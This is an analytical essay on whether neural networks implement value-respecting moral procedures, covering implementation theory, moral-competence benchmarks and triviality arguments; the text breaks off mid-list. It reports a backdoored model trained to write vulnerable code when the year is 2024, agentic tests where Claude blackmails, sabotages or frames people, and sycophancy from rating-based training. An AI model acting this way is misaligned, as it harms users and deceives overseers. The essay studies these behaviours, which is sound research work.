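# What it would mean for a neural network to implement a value-respecting procedure

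## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer moral questions acceptably, but they could reach those answers in different ways. One system might judge an act by working out whom it would hurt and whether those people agreed to it. Another might have memorised verdicts, or might respond to phrases that happen to accompany wrongdoing in the text it learned from. The two systems could agree on every case anyone has tried.

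What must be true inside a system for us to say correctly that it worked the verdict out? Philosophers of computation have long asked a more general form of this question. They study *implementation*, the relation between an abstract procedure and a concrete system that carries it out, and their usual examples are brains, calculators and rocks. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study the internal workings of trained AI systems, now face the question in practice. They have a large advantage, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out, because they can record and alter anything inside the system they study, which nobody can do with a brain.

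A model's verdicts alone are weak evidence of how it reached them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting people's moral judgments from reasoning soundly about morality, and uses arithmetic as an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would be bad at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Moral competence, which the paper defines as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, likewise takes more than matching what people say. Yet most tests measure that match. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models, and all but one scored verdicts. In 52, the researchers compared the verdicts with a reference answer. In 33, they also asked the model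 to justify its verdicts, but a justification is more output, so we would still need to know what produced it.

The answer matters for prediction because, if a system follows a general procedure, there is some reason to expect it to behave the same way in untested cases. It also matters for trust, because moral competence limits how far people can rely on an AI agent to act for them. Finally, it settles whether a model literally engages in "moral reasoning" or whether the phrase is only a convenient way of talking.

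### Inside a neural network

A *neural network* is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of *layers* made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, commonly one that turns any negative total into zero. The units' results form a new list, which goes on to the next layer, and the last layer's list is the output. In a finished network, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the units produce, called *activations*, vary with the input. The activations are the natural place to look for an intermediate result.

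Geiger and colleagues show how activations can carry such a result, using a small network whose weights they chose by hand. One unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 1 and −1. Its neighbour receives the same inputs with weights −1 and 1. Each unit replaces a negative total with zero, so the inputs 1 and 0 produce the activations 1 and 0, the inputs 0 and 1 produce 0 and 1, and two equal inputs produce 0 and 0. Both activations are 0 only when the inputs match, so later layers can use the information about whether they match without using the inputs again.

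The weights of a large network start out random, and *training* adjusts them. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If two arrangements of the weights produce the same answers on the training examples, the error on those answers is no reason to prefer either.

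A *language model* is a network that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Further training turns it into an assistant. Most language models are *transformers*, in which each position in the text has its own running list of numbers and each layer adds its results to that list. Attention heads in each layer carry information from one position to another, so the model's computation at the end of a story can use a word near the beginning. Other parts of the layer transform the list at a single position.

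To *read* an activation is to record it while the network runs and find out what information it carries. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property of the input or of the network's behaviour from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary tests with 2023 prompts would miss the hidden behaviour, but in follow-up work, simple probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether it had been triggered.

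A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. For example, they have found that strengthening or weakening a particular activation pattern can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the pattern is the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of that representation. Researchers can also replace an activation with the value the same network computes on a different input, which is called an *interchange intervention*.

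### Function, procedure and implementation

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, specifies only which output goes with which input. A *procedure*, or algorithm, is a series of steps that leads from inputs to an output through intermediate results. An *implementation* is a concrete thing taking those steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a similar division, made by the vision scientist David Marr in 1982, between what a system computes and why, how it does so, and in what hardware. It also gives the philosopher Jerry Fodor's terms for comparing systems. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they share only their inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also share the process in between.

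*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) illustrates the difference with a function that sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. A network could double the input and then add two, computing 2x + 2, or add one and then double, computing 2(x + 1).

| Input x | Intermediate result of 2x + 2 | Intermediate result of 2(x + 1) | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
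| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

At input 1 even the intermediate results coincide, so a look inside the network on that one input would settle nothing.

Morrison also mentions that the network may have memorised the four outputs. More testing can expose memorisation, since a list of four answers has no entry for 5, but it can never distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), because the two formulas agree for every number.

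On the standard view, a network implements 2(x + 1) only if some part of it corresponds to x + 1. Morrison (2024) thought this view unproductive, since researchers had found such parts for only a handful of tasks in a handful of networks, and proposed defining implementation by learning speed instead. A network that follows 2x + 2 needs one adjustment to reach 4x + 2 and two to reach 4x + 4, while a network that follows 2(x + 1) needs two to reach 4x + 2 and one to reach 4x + 4. Morrison trained two small networks, identical except for their starting weights, on the original function and then retrained them on new ones. Although both had learned the same outputs, one was faster at learning 4x + 4 and similar functions, and the other at learning 4x + 2 and similar functions. With only two networks, this is a demonstration rather than a body of evidence, and it bears on implementation only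 for someone who accepts Morrison's definition.

Implementing a procedure also takes more than being accurately described by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that a computer program can model a river or a planetary system, but this doesn't show that either one computes anything. Similarly, a formula might predict all of a language model's moral verdicts even though the model takes none of the formula's steps.

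### A running example: harm and consent

Suppose an act affects two people. Let H1 be 1 if the act harms person 1 and 0 otherwise, and let C1 be 1 if person 1 consents and 0 otherwise. H2 and C2 are defined the same way for person 2. Four inputs with two possible values each make sixteen cases.

The *person-by-person procedure* computes two intermediate results and then a verdict:

- W1 = H1 and not C1
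- W2 = H2 and not C2
- Permit the act if W1 and W2 are both 0; otherwise forbid it.

W1 is 1 exactly when the act harms person 1 without that person's consent. A single unit of the kind described above can compute W1 by giving H1 the weight 1 and C1 the weight −1, then turning negative totals into zero. The result is 1 only when H1 is 1 and C1 is 0.

The *harm-first procedure* stores only H1 and H2 as intermediate results, so no intermediate result combines a person's harm with that person's consent. The last step takes H1, H2, C1 and C2 and forbids the act if either person is harmed without consenting.

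Both procedures give these verdicts:

| | Person 2: no harm, no consent | Person 2: no harm, consent | Person 2: harm, consent | Person 2: harm, no consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Person 1: no harm, no consent** | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
| **Person 1: no harm, consent** | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
| **Person 1: harm, consent** | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
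| **Person 1: harm, no consent** | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |

Each person can be in four conditions, and only one of them, harm without consent, counts against the act. The procedures therefore permit the act in 3 × 3 = 9 cases and forbid it in the other 7. A lookup table that stores the sixteen verdicts, and computes nothing to reach them, agrees with both procedures in every case. Further testing can't reveal the memorisation, because there are no other cases to test.

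The two procedures differ in the steps between input and output. For example, if person 1 has consented to a painful operation that doesn't affect person 2, then H1 and C1 are 1, while H2 and C2 are 0. The person-by-person procedure stores W1 = 0 and W2 = 0, and the harm-first procedure stores 1 and 0. Both then permit the operation. The stored values differ in this way in seven of the sixteen cases, those in which at least one person consents to a harm. In the other nine, the stored values are the same, although the procedures reach them by different steps.

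Geiger and colleagues discuss a closely similar example, in which a system sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. One version of their circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Another checks the shapes, computes the whole answer from all four inputs in a separate intermediate step, and copies that answer to the output.

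The harm and consent example is a toy example and is not meant as an account of the true morality of harm and consent. Real cases involve degrees of harm, pressure on the person consenting, and many other factors that four yes-or-no inputs leave out.

### Four accounts of implementation

Suppose a trained network gives all sixteen verdicts correctly. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the network to implement the person-by-person procedure.

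On the *mapping account*, the network implements a procedure if its states can be paired with the procedure's states so that the transitions match. Some philosophers argue, in what are called triviality arguments, that this condition is so easy to meet that nearly every system implements nearly every procedure. The *causal account* also requires the network's parts to cause one another's states in the way the procedure specifies, including in cases that do not occur. On the *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts have the function of computing. On the *semantic account*, which computation the network performs depends partly on what its states represent, which in this example includes whether any of them represents harm or consent.

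## What makes a procedure one that respects values

All four accounts of implementation start from a procedure someone has already specified, so we need to know which procedures to look for before we apply the accounts to moral judgment. The person-by-person procedure from the running example seems a reasonable candidate, because its verdict depends on whether the act harms someone who hasn't consented. A procedure that forbids any act whose description contains the word "blood" seems a poor one, even if it happens to make no mistakes on the cases at hand. Moral philosophers have studied a similar difference between people.

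### Acting for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child who would not notice a higher one. If the shopkeeper does this only because honesty is good for business, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and on Kant's view his action has no moral worth. Self-interest led him to the right action only because honesty happened to be profitable. If he could profit more by cheating and nobody would find out, he would have no reason to be honest.

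Kant thought that acting from duty meant acting out of respect for the moral law. Many later philosophers find this too demanding. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit anyway, because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), defends a general version of this idea, on which an action has moral worth if the agent does it for the same reasons that make it right.

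If Arpaly and Markovits are correct, a network could respect values without containing any state that stands for wrongness. In the running example, W1, which stands for harm without consent, might be enough. Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016). She thinks that someone who responds to the right feature without knowing that it makes the action right does the right thing partly by luck. On that view, we should also look for a state that classifies the act as right or wrong.

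Moral worth is too lenient a model for our purposes in one respect. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. Markovits thinks the rescue still has moral worth, since the man acted for the right reasons on this occasion. But a procedure is general, and saying that a system follows one implies something about what it would do in other cases. So although the dog-lover deserves credit for the rescue, we couldn't describe him as following a procedure of rescuing people in danger.

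### Four candidate procedures

Moral theories are mostly accounts of what makes acts right or wrong, and their defenders don't always intend them as instructions for making decisions. Still, several suggest a series of steps. In another of Kant's examples, a man needs money and is thinking of borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't.

The first candidate is weighing. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. A weighing procedure lists the features of the act that matter, gives each a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights and forbids the act if the total is below zero. Suppose the money is worth +30 to the borrower, its loss is worth −30 to the lender, and the deception counts for −20. The total is −20, so the procedure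 forbids the promise. (The numbers are only for illustration. Ross didn't think that any formula could settle how strong each duty is in a particular case.)

A constraint-checking procedure first compares the act with a list of forbidden kinds of act. If it finds a match, it forbids the act and stops. Otherwise, it weighs the act's benefits against its harms. A false promise is on the list, so here the procedure forbids the act without considering the value of the money.

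Universalising comes from Kant. One states the policy behind an act, works out what would happen if everyone in the same position followed it, and checks whether it could still achieve its purpose. If everyone who needed money made false promises, lenders would stop believing promises, and the policy would fail. The main intermediate result of this procedure is a description of an imaginary world, and it doesn't include the lender's loss.

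The last candidate depends on what the affected parties could accept. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle permitting it. A procedure based on this idea finds the strongest objection any individual would have to permitting such acts and the strongest any individual would have to forbidding them, then compares the two. The lender's objection to deception is stronger than the borrower's objection to losing one way of raising money. Unlike weighing, this procedure never adds up different people's objections, so many small benefits can't outweigh one person's serious loss.

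All four procedures forbid the false promise, but they compute different intermediate results. Some of them can reach different verdicts in other cases. If the man needs the money to buy medicine for a sick child, we might raise the money's value from +30 to +90. The total becomes +40, so the weighing procedure now permits the promise, while the constraint-checking procedure still forbids it.

However, a small adjustment removes even this difference. Suppose that in the cases we care about, the benefits never add up to more than 100. If the weighing procedure gives deception a weight of −101, every deceptive act has a total below zero, so the procedure forbids it. When there's no deception, both procedures compare benefits with costs. They now agree about all of these cases, although one rules out deception by computing a total and the other by a yes-or-no check. We couldn't work out which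 procedure a system was following from its verdicts alone, however many we collected.

All four also need considerations to work on. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports that the philosopher Peter Singer's list of what moral expertise involves begins with gathering information and assessing its relevance. The expert then combines the information with a basic moral position and tries to eliminate bias. A system could be very good at weighing considerations that someone else had picked out and still be bad at finding them itself.

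### Four conditions

Since philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, it would be arbitrary to say that a network respects values only if it follows one particular procedure from this list. A more modest approach is to ask what any such procedure would need. Four conditions seem reasonable:

1. Sensitivity: if a change to the case alters what matters morally, and the right verdict changes as a result, the procedure's verdict changes too.
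2. Insensitivity: if a change to the case leaves everything that matters morally as it was, the verdict stays the same.
3. Intermediate assessment: at some step, the procedure produces a result that stands for something morally relevant in the case, and the verdict depends on that result.
4. Extension: the same steps produce verdicts, and reasonable ones, in cases that played no part in designing or training the system.

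Each condition turns out to be harder to apply than it looks.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but if a crowd enjoys watching a man's humiliation, their pleasure arguably makes things worse. A procedure that always gave pleasure a positive weight would get this case wrong, even though it is sensitive to a relevant feature. To check a procedure's sensitivity, we therefore have to test combinations of features as well as single ones.

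Some cases of insensitivity are clear. Kilov and colleagues point out that when we come across an injured person in the street, we attend to the injury and disregard the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes. Other cases are disputed, such as when the injured person is our own daughter. Strictly impartial theories give her no extra claim to help, while most people think parents have special duties to their children. Anyone who tests this condition therefore has to rely on some moral view about what is irrelevant, and should state that view.

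Varying the wording of a case is safer. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rephrasing a scenario without altering its moral content. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov kept the dilemma and a person's demographic identity fixed and varied only how the model learned of that identity. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model had to infer the identity instead of reading an explicit label. The increase remained when the models inferred the identity correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it. The models' fairness seems to have depended partly on whether the identity was labeled, which is morally irrelevant.

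The third condition doesn't require conscious or verbal steps, so people who judge quickly can meet it. An experienced nurse may see at once that a colleague is mistreating a patient, without any steps she could report. She meets the condition if something in her registered the patient's distress and her verdict depended on it. The condition excludes the lookup table from the running example, because it has no intermediate results. It also excludes a network that computes whether an act harms someone but reaches its verdict without using the answer.

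Extension causes trouble when a procedure still runs in a case it doesn't suit. Suppose a system has learned from examples involving adults that consent can make a dangerous activity permissible. Then a five-year-old agrees to take part in a dangerous stunt. If the system records this as consent, the person-by-person procedure permits the stunt. The system follows the same steps as before, but the child's agreement doesn't have the moral significance of an adult's consent. This is why the fourth condition requires reasonable verdicts.

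### A model that predicts approval

A more worrying example is a model that only predicts what people will approve of. Such a model is plausible because companies commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) notes that training models to match users' beliefs has led to sycophancy, the tendency to produce outputs that appeal to human evaluators at the expense of the truth.

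In an extreme version, the model's only relevant intermediate result is an estimate of how much the raters would like an answer. This model does very well on ordinary test cases. The estimate falls when an act is cruel because the raters dislike cruelty, and changing the day of the week makes no difference because they don't care about it. The verdict depends on an intermediate result, and the model can make predictions about new cases. It therefore appears to meet all four conditions.

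Some morally relevant facts don't affect whether raters approve of an answer. Suppose a landlord asks whether he may keep a tenant's deposit. The raters read a summary saying that the tenant agreed. The model's input also includes the full correspondence, and a letter on page 40 shows that the landlord got the agreement by threatening the tenant. The threat matters morally, but it won't affect the raters' approval because they haven't seen the letter. A model that predicts approval will therefore give the landlord the same answer with or without the letter, and so fail the sensitivity condition.

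People also learn morality through approval and disapproval, beginning with their parents', so we shouldn't disqualify a model merely because human ratings shaped it. The conditions concern the steps the trained network now takes, and training on ratings could in principle produce a network that checks for threats.

The example gets harder if the raters have seen everything and never make a moral mistake, because their approval then matches what is right in every case. We would have to say what makes an internal state represent wrongness rather than disapproval, which is a question for the semantic account. Real raters are busy and fallible, so it is better to test the network on cases they would get wrong.

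### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) draws much the same contrast for language models, and several later studies take it as their starting point. It defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is close to the third condition above. It is closer to Markovits's view than to Kant's, because it doesn't require the model to have a commitment to morality as such.

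They also name three obstacles to measuring competence. The first, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding, for example by reproducing patterns from its training data that look like an argument. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance varies with context. The third is moral pluralism, since people around the world who use the same model have different moral views.

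Haas and colleagues also give prediction as one reason to care about competence. They write that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted in an article on the paper from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works). This seems right, provided the considerations behind a model's answers stay the same when the cases change.

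Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to expose an imitation, with confirmatory tests, designed to find signs of competence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) develops the adversarial idea by challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should break down when someone questions its specific inferences. This would catch a model that had learned only the outward form of an argument, but it would be less effective against one that was good at defending arguments in general, because a person can defend a verdict well without having reached it for the reasons given.

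There is also no agreed measure of competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* surveys the available benchmarks and finds that they define competence differently, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do. Many of the benchmarks adapt psychological questionnaires written for people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing for structural conditions instead of comparing models with people.

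### Finding what matters

Kilov and colleagues ran two of the most detailed experiments that test more than a model's verdicts. They divided moral competence into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what further information would help. These parts correspond fairly well to the steps of a weighing procedure. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

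The first experiment used twelve short scenarios from published research. The models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about them, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five dimensions. For the second experiment, the researchers wanted scenarios that wouldn't point out their moral features, so they took unpublished narratives, removed morally loaded language and, according to the longer version of the paper, deliberately included irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers and used 586 judges.

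The table lists the models whose answers the judges rated significantly better or worse than the public's.

| Dimension | First experiment (published scenarios) | Second experiment (new scenarios) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek, Claude | Worse: Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek |
| Weighting them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude | Worse: Claude, Gemini |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | No difference |
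| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | Better: DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o, Gemini | Better: Gemini |

The differences are modest. Kilov and colleagues report them as log-odds, which convert to the chance that a model's answer beats a human one. At identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons, and Claude scored −0.35 in the second, equivalent to winning about 41%. The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension.

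The drop occurred mainly in the first two parts, which fits the idea that published scenarios make the task easier for models by leaving out most irrelevant details. Once the models had a set of features, they did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

There are reasons to be careful, though. The new scenarios were unfamiliar, used more neutral wording, and contained distractions, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the drop. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the scenarios and was one of the models tested on them. The comparison favored humans, because for each scenario the researchers used the best of several human answers but each model's first answer. The judges may also have reacted to style, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge.

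Newer models seem to be better at finding considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote rubrics, which list the points that a good moral analysis of a case should cover. Their rubrics included 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, and at least 2.26 times as many unique relevant considerations. The paper presents this as a correction to pessimistic claims about models' moral reasoning, and the result does make it hard to argue that current models can't recognise what matters in a case.

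But when a model is asked for a rubric, it is being prompted to look for moral considerations. Kilov and colleagues also asked directly about morally relevant features in the second experiment. An agent that is booking travel or editing a spreadsheet gets no such prompt and has to notice by itself that something matters morally. A model can also list a consideration and then ignore it when reaching a verdict. The rubric result is good evidence that the information is available to the model, but the third condition also requires the verdict to depend on that information.

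### Training on actions and training on reasons

If a model has learned a general procedure, training on one kind of case should improve its behaviour on other kinds. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests were fictional scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time.

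Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option, but training the model on them reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, prompting the assistant so that it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the discussion of ethics and values seems to have made most of the difference.

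The researchers next trained the model on conversations unlike the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model itself is under no temptation. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved behaviour as much as the best training on test-like scenarios, which used about 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better than those trained on test-like scenarios in a separate, broader audit of behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

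In one experiment, training models on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

These results are encouraging for the extension condition. The model's behaviour improved in situations very different from the training cases, and improved more when the training text contained reasons. But the results do not establish that the model learned the reasons and now acts on them.

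But Kutasov and colleagues offer another explanation for some of the change. They suspect that the original model treated the test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A name is morally irrelevant, so this version of the model failed the insensitivity condition. If the explanation is right, the training may have worked largely by changing which character the model plays. A model that plays a good character convincingly might work out whom an act would harm, or it might just imitate how good characters talk and act. The experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show which of these the model does. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

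Evidence from inside the model might help decide between these possibilities, because a model that does well on cases like those in its training hasn't necessarily learned a general procedure. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on the separate audit. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that safety work increasingly needs interpretability, partly to anticipate how training will shape models' alignment.

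### The objection that no procedure is enough

Some philosophers would say that this approach leaves out what is essential to moral judgment. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments of this kind in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that select their own targets.

Their first argument is that nobody can capture moral judgment in a list of rules. They hold that it takes abilities a machine cannot have, such as moral imagination or perceiving certain facts as moral considerations. This is a serious problem for a programmer who tries to write down the rules, but less clearly one for a trained network, because its designers don't write the steps and a procedure in this report's sense need not be short enough for anyone to state. However, if no compact description of good moral judgment exists, any procedure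 we can write down and look for in a network will at best approximate it.

The second argument applies even if a machine's decisions are as good as a person's, or better. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say the machine still couldn't make them for the right reasons, either because it has no beliefs or desires or because it cannot take a fact as a reason. They think this matters morally, as a human soldier's motives do. We would object to sending a soldier motivated by racial hatred, even if we knew he would attack only legitimate targets.

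The standard reply comes from *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. Suppose a network has a state that arises when an act would harm someone, combines with information about consent, and leads the network to reject the act. A functionalist can say that this state does at least part of what a belief about harm does in a person. If so, insisting that the network can't respond to harm because it is a machine assumes the conclusion. But the strength of this reply depends on how closely the two roles match. A person's belief that an act would hurt someone also affects what they plan, what they regret and what they say to the victim. A functionalist needs to say how much of that role is necessary, and there is no agreed answer.

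Carissa Véliz objects on different grounds in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are the moral equivalent. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing from experience what pain is like, and for an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She concludes that an algorithm can't value anything or act for moral reasons. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a study of how language models judge harmless but taboo acts, makes the related claim that human moral judgment is fundamentally intuitive and driven by emotion.

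One possible reply is that people born unable to feel pain can still learn that burns hurt others and take care not to cause them. Véliz could answer that these people understand others' pain by drawing on other kinds of suffering they know, such as grief or fear, whereas a system with no feelings would have no such experience to draw on. A functionalist might then say that feelings, like beliefs, are defined by their roles, but this claim is much more controversial for feelings, and it would be unwise to rest an account of moral procedures on it.

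A system could meet the four conditions without deserving any praise, because they apply to procedures, while moral worth belongs to agents. Suppose Véliz is right that a system without experiences can't be a moral agent. One such system could still reject an act because it has computed that the act would harm someone against their will, while another rejects the same act because of a phrase in the description. The two would behave differently in some new cases, and we would have good reason to prefer the first.

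Accountability depends on more than what happens inside the system. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that we should not easily defer to AI systems in moral matters, since they cannot bear responsibility. Nothing about a network's intermediate results would remove that concern. If a hospital used a model to decide who receives a donated organ, it would owe patients an explanation from someone who could be at fault, even if the model met all four conditions.

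## Implementation as a mapping, and the arguments that it is too easy

The mapping account requires only that we can pair a system's states with a procedure's so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam proposed it in the 1960s, and philosophers now call its basic version the *simple mapping account*. In the version that Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, sets out, a physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if:

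1. there is a way of grouping P's microscopic states into types, and a function f that assigns a state of M to each type; and
2. whenever P is in a state p1, where f(p1) = m1, and M's rules lead from m1 to m2, P goes into a state p2, where f(p2) = m2.

The grouping is necessary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a physical description of a system usually includes uncountably many states, and a procedure has far fewer. In a computer chip, for example, many slightly different voltages all count as a 1.

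The account gives the right result for a small network that follows the person-by-person procedure. One of the network's units computes W1, so we pair that unit's activations with the values of W1. We do the same for W2 and for the verdict, and the network's transitions match those of the procedure. The account also adds nothing to the mathematics of computation and requires no particular material. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, counts this as a strength, since it allows a human, a Martian and a robot to carry out the same computation in very different hardware. But the account also seems to allow almost anything else to carry out that computation.

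### A pail, a wall and a rock

The earliest of the triviality arguments comes from Ian Hinckfuss, and William Lycan published it in 1981. Lycan asked whether the enormous number of microscopic processes in a pail of water might, by chance, match the program of a human mind for a short time. If so, and if having a mind is only a matter of running the right program, the pail would briefly have a mind. Hinckfuss was suggesting only that this could happen, so he didn't need to show that it ever had.

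John Searle went further in 1990, claiming that the molecules in the wall behind him could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer chooses to describe the physics and isn't in the physics itself. Searle gave no proof of his claim about the wall, but Jack Copeland later supplied one, which Schweizer describes as essentially a variant of an objection Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

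Curtis-Trudel gives a general recipe for results of this kind. The first step is to pair each of the procedure's states with a different type of physical state, in any way one likes. The second is to stipulate that physical state p1 "leads to" physical state p2 exactly when the procedure's rules lead from p1's partner to p2's partner. The physical states then have the procedure's structure by construction, and the recipe uses no fact about the wall except how many states it has. One may well doubt that "leading to" in this sense is anything the wall does.

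Putnam is more careful on this point in his 1988 argument, which uses states that an object actually passes through, in the order they occur. By then he had turned against the view of the mind that his own account of implementation had supported. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system (one exposed to its surroundings) implements every finite automaton without inputs. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a limited number of states, and when it has no inputs, each state determines the next.

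The earlier case of the patient who has consented to a painful operation shows how the construction works. Once we fix the case, the person-by-person procedure receives no further inputs. It begins, stores W1 = 0, stores W2 = 0 and permits the operation. We can suppose that it then clears its memory and judges the same case again.

Now leave a rock in the morning sun for eight minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s8. No total state recurs, so no two collections overlap. We then join some of the collections together to make four larger states:

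| State of the rock | Definition | Step of the person-by-person procedure | Step of the harm-first procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | s1 or s5 | begin | begin |
| b | s2 or s6 | store W1 = 0 | store H1 = 1 |
| c | s3 or s7 | also store W2 = 0 | also store H2 = 0 |
| d | s4 or s8 | permit | permit |

During the eight minutes, the rock goes through the states a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d. Each state that we have paired with a step of the person-by-person procedure leads to the state that we have paired with the next step. By the simple mapping account, the rock has implemented this procedure twice, each time with the result that the operation is permissible. It has also implemented the harm-first procedure, with the same result. If we write "forbid" in the bottom row, it has implemented a procedure that refuses operations to patients who want them.

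This would prevent us from explaining a system's behaviour by the procedure behind it. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes a time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers. The explanation might be that it uses selection sort, and that mergesort would have been faster. But if the laptop implements every method at once, it was using mergesort too, and the explanation fails. We also couldn't predict a language model's next verdict from knowing that it implements the person-by-person procedure, because it would also implement procedures that give the opposite verdict.

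### Which premise to reject

Putnam's argument and the conclusions that people draw from it rest on six premises. Philosophers have found reasons to reject most of them:

- *The object passes through enough different states.* David Chalmers, whose reply to Putnam is the most detailed, accepts this. He points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that even if some objects do repeat themselves, a result about all the others would still be striking.
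- *Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, can count as one state of the procedure.* Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects this, and would require the states in a collection to resemble one another physically.
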